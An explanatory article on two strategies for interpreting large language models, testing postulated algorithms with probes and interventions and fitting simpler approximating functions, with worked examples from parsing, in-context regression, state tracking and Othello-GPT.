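# Two strategies for interpreting large language models: testing a postulated representation, and reverse-engineering a simpler approximating function

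## Two ways to explain what a language model computes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Engineers choose the general form of the network, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its numerical parameters (weights) until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and its developers rarely know what they are. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out these rules.

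Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture notes for mathematicians and physicists, sorts attempts to interpret these models into two strategies. One is to guess how the model does a task and test the guess. The other is to fit a simpler function to the model and work out what that function does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the field in a similar but not identical way. Following one sentence through a model helps show what either strategy has to explain.

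### What a transformer does with a sentence

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". The software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, this vector has 12,288 entries. The model also adds a code for each token's position, because the next step, attention, doesn't account for word order by itself.

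The vectors then go through a stack of layers, in which two kinds alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. For position i, the layer compares the vector uᵢ with the vector uⱼ at every position j up to and including i, and computes a weight

cᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ·B·uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·B·uₖ),

where k runs over the same positions, so that the weights for each i add up to one. The output at position i is W Σⱼ cᵢⱼuⱼ. Training sets the matrices B and W. B governs which tokens count, and W governs what passes across from them. In the example, a large weight between "is" and "France" would bring information about France to the position where the network has to produce the next word. Each attention layer runs many copies of this calculation side by side, every copy with its own B and W. These copies are the attention heads, and GPT-3 has 96 of them in a layer.

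Feed-forward layers process each position separately. In the textbook form, such a layer multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets the negative entries of the result to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. Without the zeroing step, it could compute only linear functions.

Each layer adds its output to the vector already at that position, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, so an early layer can pass information to a much later one. After the last layer, the network multiplies the sum at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities.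 If the network predicts correctly, "Paris" receives a high probability.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position. A representation is the way activations encode a piece of information, such as which country the sentence names. We have no reason to expect a single entry of the vector to stand for the country because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

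### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

A researcher who has a model's weights can compute any activation on any input and rerun the model with any part changed, while neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. Outsiders often lack this access too, since companies keep the weights of many leading models private. But a large model has a great many weights. Douglas gives the number as roughly 12Dp², where D is the depth of the network (96 for GPT-3) and p is the length of the embedding. For GPT-3, this is about 174 billion.

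One could in principle write out a language model's entire computation as a single enormous formula. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, agree, but deny that the formula would explain why the model behaves as it does in any particular context. Saying that the model multiplies matrices or predicts the next token only redescribes the behavior that needs explaining.

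Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the formula lacks compactness. Tic-tac-toe, their example, has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found comparably short rules for Go, though people have long written instruction books for it. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with broad abilities resemble Go, because much of what such a network has learned is arbitrary detail about the world (balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them), which does not compress. They conclude that researchers should study how networks learn, since the code for learning fits on a few screens.

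The argument is a good one against expecting a short description of a whole language model. It is weaker against a short description of how the model does one narrow task, and most interpretability research has studied one task or one part of a model at a time. The drawback is that an explanation of one task may not help explain another.

### Douglas's two strategies

In the hypothesis-first strategy, a researcher writes down a representation and a computation that would do the task, then looks for evidence that the model uses them. For the sentence about France, the researcher might guess that the model finds the country, looks up its capital, and outputs the capital. This is a candidate algorithm, a step-by-step procedure with named intermediate variables, here the country and the capital. Douglas's main linguistic example is a procedure for parsing sentences. The researcher can devise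 such a procedure without looking much at the model, and can derive predictions from it straight away. For example, the procedure may need a certain number of layers, so smaller models should fail, or it may go wrong on particular trick inputs.

Other predictions concern the activations, and researchers test these mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as the country, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, although the network may not use it. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation during a run to see how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues describe copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This test locates only what differs between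 the two prompts, and not what they share, such as the requirement that the answer be a city.

Douglas notes that neuroscience has long worked this way and cites David Marr's book on vision. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. One of Marr's illustrations was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same in whatever order the cashier rings up the items. This is a property of addition, so it holds whether the machine contains gears or chips. The hypothesis-first strategy starts from facts like this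 and works down towards the weights.

In the approximation-first strategy, the researcher instead picks a class of functions simpler than transformers, searches it for one that comes close to the function the model computes, and reverse-engineers that approximating function. The researcher doesn't have to guess the algorithm in advance, which is an advantage because networks can learn methods that nobody would have proposed. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method researchers worked out only afterwards. The drawback is that the fit is seldom perfect, so every conclusion depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely the approximating function reproduces the network, on which inputs and by what measure. The simpler function may also be no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording reported that nobody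 could readily compress image classifiers below about 100,000 free parameters, and that the compressed versions made no more sense to a human reader.

Douglas's example of a simpler class is digital circuits, which are networks of logic gates that act on bits. Complexity theory gives some reason to choose circuits. Roughly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can compute using threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. But a circuit that matches a transformer may still be too large to read.

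Interpretability papers also use "circuit" to mean a subset of the network's own components that carries out some task, as Douglas does a few pages earlier. The best-known example of such a subnetwork circuit is the induction head, an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", it raises the probability of B. A subnetwork circuit keeps the original heads and their weights, whereas a digital circuit replaces them with gates.

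Douglas writes of the two strategies that "There is no guarantee that they will work", but he thinks both are worth trying. He says that understanding language models may take ideas nobody has had yet. He also doubts that reducing a network to digital circuits, even correctly, would explain how it learned what it does.

### Components for roles, roles for components

Sharkey and colleagues sort methods by what the researcher starts with. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a role, such as "stands for the country", and looks for the component of the network that fills it. In reverse engineering, the researcher starts with a component and tries to find its role. This involves splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

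In concept-based interpretability, a direction in the activations that tracks the country would be a sufficient explanation, even without an account of what the model does with that information. Douglas also requires an algorithm or circuit that describes the computation, together with arguments that the trained model implements it.

Reverse engineering in Sharkey's sense differs in kind from Douglas's approximation-first strategy. It divides the network itself into parts, and the main difficulty is deciding where to divide it. Single neurons and single attention heads make poor units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Douglas's strategy works on a replacement, so it doesn't have to divide the original network, and the main difficulty is establishing whether the replacement behaves like the network.

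In practice the two approaches overlap. The most popular way of splitting a language model into parts is to fit sparse networks to its activations and treat their units as the parts, which also replaces the model with an approximation. Subnetwork circuits combine the two approaches as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a "where-then-what" approach, which first finds a circuit that replicates the model's behaviour and then interprets its components. The paper defines a circuit's error as the share of test inputs on which its output differs from the full model's. A researcher who measures fidelity this way is using part of the network as an approximating function for the whole.

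### Linear encoding

Probes and sparse networks usually rely on linear encoding, the assumption that each concept has its own vector and that an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each cᵢ is the vector for one concept. In Sharkey and colleagues' version, a vector's length also represents the intensity of its concept. In word embeddings, for example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender.

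The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method. The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear, but there are counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up a plane and has no single direction for "more". The hypothesis can accommodate such cases if a feature may occupy several dimensions, and Sharkey and colleagues note that its definition has moved toward allowing this. The weak form is that some features are linear, which is almost impossible to refute and doesn't guarantee that the next feature someone studies will be linear.

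Lee and colleagues want every such claim to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The dataset alone can make a large difference. One well-known set of word embeddings scored 75% on analogy puzzles of the king-and-queen type but below 30% on a larger collection of them.

### What an explanation is for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. The reference to mechanisms matters because people can sometimes predict a model's behaviour quite well without knowing them. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective alone that language models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. This held for GPT-4, which Ku and colleagues report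 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. But the prediction doesn't identify where in the network the count goes wrong, or what to change to correct it.

Millière and Buckner think the special merit of mechanistic explanations is that they show where one can intervene in a system to change it. Someone who could explain how a model completes "The capital of France is" should be able to predict what it will do with a country that has recently moved its capital, and to identify which activation to change so that it names the new capital and still answers correctly for France.

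## Writing down a candidate algorithm and deriving what it predicts

Parsing a sentence means working out which words form phrases and which phrases combine into larger ones. The claim that language models parse is not testable by itself. Douglas calls the general idea that these models have learned rules and algorithms like those linguists write down a "vague hypothesis", and adds that researchers can make it precise in many ways. One way is to specify a grammar, an algorithm that uses it, and a set of weights that would let a transformer run the algorithm. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) did all three in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, then looked for signs of the algorithm in trained models.

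### The Inside-Outside algorithm

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols, such as "a verb phrase can become a verb followed by a noun". In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each symbol add up to 1. The grammar generates a sentence by starting from the symbol S (sentence) and applying rules at random until only words remain. The rules applied form the sentence's parse tree.

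The headline "British left waffles" has two readings: British people left some waffles behind, or the British left is dithering. This toy grammar allows both:

- S → N VP (0.5) or NP V (0.5)
- VP → V N (1), and NP → Adj N (1)
- N → British (0.2), left (0.1), waffles (0.3) or some other noun (0.4)
- V → left (0.4), waffles (0.1) or some other verb (0.5)
- Adj → British (0.5) or some other adjective (0.5)

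One could find the probability of a sentence by listing all its trees, but the number of trees grows very fast with length. The Inside-Outside algorithm, which J. K. Baker published in 1979, works up from short spans of words to long ones instead. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A expands into exactly the words from position i to position j. For a single word this is just the probability of the rule, so α(N, 3, 3) = 0.3. For a longer span,

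α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → C D] · α(C, i, k) · α(D, k+1, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of symbols C and D and all positions k at which the span could split.

In the headline, the two-word spans give α(NP, 1, 2) = 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "British left" and α(VP, 2, 3) = 1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for "left waffles". The whole sentence can split after the first word or after the second, so

α(S, 1, 3) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.012 + 0.0025 = 0.0145.

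The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability that S expands into the words before position i, then the symbol A, then the words after position j. The algorithm computes it from the whole sentence downwards. For the verb phrase "left waffles" it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives 0.012, and dividing by 0.0145, the probability of the whole sentence, gives an 83% probability that "left waffles" is a verb phrase.

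The same quantities predict missing words. If we hide the third word, the outside probabilities at that position are 0.04 for a noun and 0.025 for a verb, so the missing word has a 62% probability of being a noun. Multiplying by the word rules' probabilities then gives "waffles" a probability of about 22%. Google trained BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads the text on both sides of a gap, to fill in hidden words in the same way. Zhao and colleagues prove that on text from a probabilistic grammar, no predictor can beat the Inside-Outside algorithm at this task. Training therefore pushes a model towards the algorithm's predictions, although any other method that gave the same probabilities would score equally well.

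### Fitting the algorithm into a transformer

The inside recursion multiplies pairs of numbers, weights them by rule probabilities and adds them up. An attention head does much the same when it computes the score uᵢ·B·uⱼ for two positions. In the construction by Zhao and colleagues, the vector at each position stores the inside probabilities of every span computed so far that starts or ends there. To extend this to the span from i to j, a head at position i looks only at position j, and its matrix B contains the probabilities of the rules for one symbol. The score then equals the inside probability of that symbol for that span. (For this to work, the construction replaces the usual exponential weighting with a function that sets negative scores to zero.)

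Each layer handles spans one word longer than the layer before. For the headline, one layer would compute the two-word spans and the next the full sentence. A second set of layers computes the outside probabilities. A sentence of L words takes 2L − 1 layers, with one head per grammatical symbol.

BERT is too small to be running this construction. An English grammar learned from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists parsed by hand, has about 1,600 symbols, and the average sentence has about 25 words. The exact construction therefore needs roughly 1,600 heads in each layer, vectors with 80,000 entries, and 50 layers. BERT has 12 heads in each layer, vectors with 768 entries, and 12 layers.

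The model could still be running an algorithm that needs less computation. Zhao and colleagues kept only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and 45 word-class symbols, then compressed the phrase probabilities so that 15 attention heads could compute them. They measured the loss in parsing accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. Averaged over sentences, F1 fell from 78.8% to 71.3%. A rule that always attaches the remaining words as a branch on the right scores below 40%. Perplexity on hidden words, roughly the number of equally likely words the predictor is choosing among, rose from 50.8 to 55.5.

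The reduced version has about as many heads as BERT. For a 25-word sentence its vectors need 1,275 entries, which is more than BERT has but not unreasonably many. The depth hardly changes. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to bring it close to BERT's, though they point out that GPT-3 has enough layers. Later theoretical work suggests that their construction requires this depth, rather than parsing itself. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that, by reusing their layers and adding padding tokens, can decide whether a sentence is grammatical in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of its length. Deciding this is easier than computing all the span probabilities, but the result is a reason not to treat 50 layers as a minimum.

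### Looking for the algorithm in trained models

A construction shows that some weights would run the algorithm, but not which weights training finds. Researchers had already used probes to recover parse trees from BERT's activations. But Maudslay and Cotterell had found that the probes did much worse on grammatical but meaningless sentences, so the probes may have relied partly on meaning. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the English grammar to generate ten million grammatical but nonsensical sentences and training models from scratch on those alone.

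The probe predicted how the depth at which neighbouring words join in the tree changes from one pair to the next, and a program built a tree from these predictions. At layer 0, before any attention, the trees scored below 41%. At the best layer of a 12-layer model, they scored 71.3% with a linear probe and 73.7% with a two-layer neural network probe, compared with 81.6% for the Inside-Outside algorithm.

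Part of this gap has little to do with parsing. The probe's input was the vectors for one word and for the end of the sentence. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave the two-layer probe the layer-0 vectors of three neighbouring words, it reached 62.7% without using the network's later layers. Most phrases are short, so a probe can predict much of the structure from nearby words. The scores also levelled off by layer 3 or 4, where the exact construction would have reached only spans of four or five words.

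Predicting span probabilities is a more specific test, because the algorithm computes them and a model with only a looser sense of grammar need not. Zhao and colleagues trained probes to predict the probability that a given span is a phrase from the final activations at its two ends. The two-layer probe's predictions had a correlation with the algorithm's values of 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans, compared with 0.88 and 0.51 for the linear probe. The two-layer probe's result for ten-word spans is weaker evidence than it looks, because that kind of probe also reached 0.68 at that length when the targets were random numbers.

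Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the probes don't establish which mechanism the model uses. The model may run the Inside-Outside algorithm or an approximation of it, or it may use a quite different mechanism whose activations happen to contain the span probabilities.

Their experiments also covered only fully trained models. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that this left open how such algorithms are learned and how much data that takes. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) followed small GPT-2-style transformers through training. The models saw all of a sentence except its last token and had to predict that token. The sentences came from an invented grammar with three levels, in which each symbol expands into two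 or three symbols of the next level, giving 1,872 possible tree shapes.

Because Parley drew the rules at random from a known pool, the loss a model should reach with a given amount of grammatical information can be calculated. With v symbols per level and a fraction f of all combinations grammatical, a model that uses only the last few tokens, and the fact that they form a group of three, should reach a loss of about ln(vf). A model that can't distinguish a group of three from a group of two should have a loss higher by (1 − f) ln 2. For v = 8 and f = 1/4, the losses are about 0.69 with that distinction and 1.21 without it. During training, the loss flattened out near 1.21, then near 0.69, and then near the lower values for models that use two and three levels of rules. At each step, a linear probe became able to decode the hidden symbol that the step required.

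The order of computation across layers also roughly matched the algorithm. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract symbol became fully decodable around the middle, and the second half of the network improved the prediction of the last token. Models trained on a single tree shape, where there is nothing to parse, did not show this pattern, and three layers were enough for them. When the trees varied, Parley could not get three-layer models to reach the best possible loss even after about ten million training steps, and conjectures that the minimum is four layers.

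This is better evidence than Zhao and colleagues had, because the loss values were fixed by theory and the single-tree models provide a comparison. But all of the evidence about the network's internals still comes from linear probes. A network that computed the sentence's structure by some other method and then used it to choose a token could show the same division into halves.

### Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

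When candidate algorithms give different answers, a researcher can compare them without examining the network's internals. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues studied this with linear regression in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). They trained a transformer only on prompts that each contained pairs (x, y), with y equal to w·x for some hidden vector of coefficients w. The transformer had to predict y for a new x.

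Textbooks offer several ways to estimate w. Least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients and gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the outputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent starts from some guess, usually zero, and moves it a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

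Suppose the prompt contains a single example, x = 2 and y = 4, and asks about x = 1. Least squares predicts 2. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 8/5 = 1.6. One step of gradient descent from zero, with a step size of 0.05, predicts 0.8.

Akyürek and colleagues first proved that transformers can carry out one step of gradient descent, or update a ridge solution to include one more example, in a fixed number of layers. They then compared trained models with each method. On inputs with eight entries, a 16-layer model agreed with least squares to within a squared error of 0.01 for almost any number of examples. It did so even with fewer than eight examples, when many coefficient vectors fit perfectly and the least-squares solution is by convention the shortest. When they added noise to the outputs, the model's answers shifted to those of ridge regression. The best-fitting λ was the ratio of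 the noise variance to the variance of the coefficients, which is the optimal value in Bayesian statistics.

Smaller models behaved differently. Those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with one layer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, although even that match was poor.

Agreement on outputs identifies the function the model computes, but not how the model computes it. Gradient descent from zero, run for long enough, reaches the same shortest least-squares solution as a method that solves the equations directly, so these tests cannot distinguish the two. Akyürek and colleagues therefore probed for intermediate values. They could decode the vector Xᵀy, which both methods use, from around layer 7 and the coefficients from around layer 12, which is the expected order. However, the network encoded both nonlinearly, while the constructions in the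 proofs store them linearly.

### Does a real language model run gradient descent?

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that a single simplified attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent, and reported finding this construction in trained transformers. It conjectured that language models in general learn from prompts by similar mechanisms. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this work, Ahn and colleagues later proved that the best possible transformer of a certain kind performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, a variant that scales the step differently in different directions.

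Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that these results concern transformers with hand-chosen weights or transformers trained on regression problems. Language models train on ordinary text, not on tasks designed to teach them to learn from examples. Some of the hand-chosen weight matrices would also be far sparser than real ones, with more than 99.99% zeros at the scale of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta.

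Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues therefore predicted that if in-context learning were gradient descent, shuffling the examples in a prompt would not change the answer. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news stories labelled by topic, in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. Versions of gradient descent that process the examples one at a time do depend on order, but less than the model did. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The fine-tuned model's ten most likely next tokens overlapped less with those from in-context learning than the tokens from two orderings of one prompt overlapped with each other.

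These results rule out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and ordinary gradient descent in that model, but they are weaker evidence against an approximate one. A transformer that reads from left to right and encodes positions could treat examples unequally while still doing something close to gradient descent. Also, in the more careful form of the hypothesis, the model updates a small implicit model somewhere in its weights. Shen and colleagues could not search every possible location, so they tried one set of matrices in a middle layer and one in a deep layer. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

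### Four kinds of prediction

A candidate algorithm can predict which errors the model will make, how large the model has to be, which intermediate values a probe can decode, and what happens to the output after an intervention. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, give a good example of how to derive such predictions before looking at a model. Their models read a series of up to 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Li and colleagues wrote down four candidates:

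- A sequential algorithm applies one reshuffling per layer.
- A parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the series is.
- An associative algorithm combines neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that each layer doubles the number covered.
- A parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which takes a fixed number of layers, and finds the rest of the answer by combining pairs.

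For 100 reshufflings, the sequential algorithm needs about 100 layers and the associative algorithm about seven, so a shallow model that succeeds can't be using the sequential one. Ruling out an algorithm this way requires a lower bound on the size it needs. The constructions by Zhao and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues only show what size is sufficient, and trained models may need less. The ridge regression construction uses vectors whose length grows with the square of the number of inputs, but trained models came close to ridge regression with vectors of length 16 for 8 inputs and 32 for 16 inputs.

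Probe results should also differ between the algorithms. The share of states that a probe can decode should rise by the same amount at each layer under the sequential algorithm, but double at each layer under the associative one. Under the parity-associative algorithm, a probe for parity (odd or even) should succeed well before a probe for the full order.

Li and colleagues intervened by changing the first reshuffling in a series, then restoring the original activations at one layer for all positions up to some point. If the model uses the associative algorithm, the number of positions they must restore to recover the original answer should double with each layer. If it uses the parity-associative algorithm, restoring activations in some middle layers should also recover part of the answer but leave its parity (odd or even) wrong.

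A parity-associative model should still get parity (odd or even) right on sequences that are too long for it to get the exact order right, whereas an associative model should start getting both wrong at the same length.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned or trained GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that some matched the associative algorithm on every test and others matched the parity-associative one. They found no evidence for the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The order of the training data alone could determine whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, so an explanation correct for one model may be wrong for another with the same architecture and training examples. They describe their tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions, since a mechanism that nobody has written down could also pass them.

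An intervention can also fail because the researcher applied it in the wrong place. Earlier studies had found that probes can easily decode, from a model's activations, which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) tested whether replacing these activations would make Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, switch to a different task. Replacing them at any one position had no effect. Replacing them at the output positions of several examples at once, about 30% of the way through the layers, made the model switch tasks 96% of the time. A candidate algorithm that represents the task at a single position would have failed this test, even though a probe could decode the task there.

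The parity-associative algorithm was new, as the clock-face method of addition had been. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal to solve the problem that way. If they had considered only the three established candidates, they could not have explained many of their models well.

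## Looking for the postulated representation with probes

Zhao and colleagues' two-layer probe could partly predict even random numbers, so a probe's score means little unless we compare it with the score the probe would get if the network did not encode the quantity.

A probing experiment starts with a quantity that the candidate algorithm needs and that the researcher can work out for every input, such as the part of speech of each word. The researcher runs the network on many sentences, records the activations at one layer, and labels each activation with the correct value. The researcher then chooses a class of probe. A linear probe only multiplies the activation by a matrix, while a two-layer neural network can detect more complicated patterns. The researcher trains the probe on some of the sentences to predict the value from the activation, without changing the network's weights, and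 measures its accuracy on the rest. Finally, the researcher repeats the experiment on something that should not contain the quantity, such as the activations of a network with random weights.

### Parse trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested a precise guess about how a network might encode syntax. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", because the chef was out of food. "Store" is four links from "was", although the two words are next to each other. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of the links, because words at distance 1 must be directly linked.

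The guess is that some matrix B turns activations into vectors whose squared distances equal the distances in the tree. For words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the squared distance is

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training adjusts B to minimise |d_T(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)²|, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence, where d_T(i, j) is the distance between words i and j in a tree that a linguist has drawn.

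Suppose activations had only three entries, with (0, 0, 5) for "chef", (1, 0, −2) for "was" and (0, √3, 5) for "store". The squared distance from "chef" is 1 + 49 = 50 to "was" and 3 to "store", so "chef" is closer to the wrong word. If B deletes the third entry, which might encode something unrelated to syntax, the squared distances become 1 from "chef" to "was", 3 from "chef" to "store", and 1 + 3 = 4 from "was" to "store", which equal the numbers of links between the words.

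Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this worked better in practice, but squaring also has a geometric justification. If each link in a tree is a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, two words k links apart are at a squared distance of k, so squared distances can match any tree. Unsquared distances can't match a tree in which three words attach to the same word.

To score the probe, a program builds the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and calculates the share of its links that are correct. This share was 82.5% for the best layer of the larger BERT model and 77.0% for ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. Linking every word to the next one gets 48.9% of the links right. A more demanding baseline, which passes ELMo's context-free word vectors through a layer of the same size as ELMo's but with random weights, scored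 59.8%, so training accounts for about 17 of ELMo's 77 points. The matrix B could also project the activations from 768 or 1,024 dimensions down to 64 or 128 without losing accuracy.

The probe tests only this encoding. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that squared distances alone can't give the type or direction of each link, such as which word is the subject of which verb. Hewitt and Manning needed another probe for direction, in which the length of a word's projected vector matches its depth in the tree. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that that kind of probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax.

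### When the probe learns the task itself

Most activations retain the identity of the word they belong to, so a probe for parts of speech can do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb", without any information about the word's role in the sentence. If the activations retain everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task computable from the input. Such a probe might be a good parser itself, in which case we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

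Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task assigns each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Walk" might always get the label "preposition". The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

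On the first layer of ELMo, with 45 part-of-speech tags, the results were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends. Here the two-layer probe did slightly better on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the usual way to keep probes simple, but it didn't reliably help.

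Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may reflect easier access to the identity of the word.

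Selectivity is measured on the assumption that success on the control task is due entirely to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which prompts the language model itself for the label, scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The network's activations make words easy to tell apart, which also helps any probe learn random labels. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the property is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the standard check.

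### The Othello board

Researchers can compute the correct state of a board game after every move, whereas in language nobody knows for certain which representation a model ought to have. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can alter discs far from the square where it was played.

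The network, Othello-GPT, was a transformer with eight layers, activations of 512 entries and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

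Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they had on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the trained network's best layer but about 26% on the random network, so the extra power of the probe couldn't explain the low error rate. They concluded that the network does represent the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

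To find out whether the network uses this representation, they changed the board that the probe read from the activations. For example, they might turn one disc from white to black. Training a probe adjusts its weights until its output matches the true board. Here they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x, by repeated steps of

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the altered board, and α is the step size. They did this at the position of the latest move, in the fourth layer and every later one, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they let the network predict the next move.

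If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's N most likely moves should be exactly those. Li, Hopkins and colleagues counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. In 1,000 test positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions, they altered the board to one that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it can't have memorised the answers.

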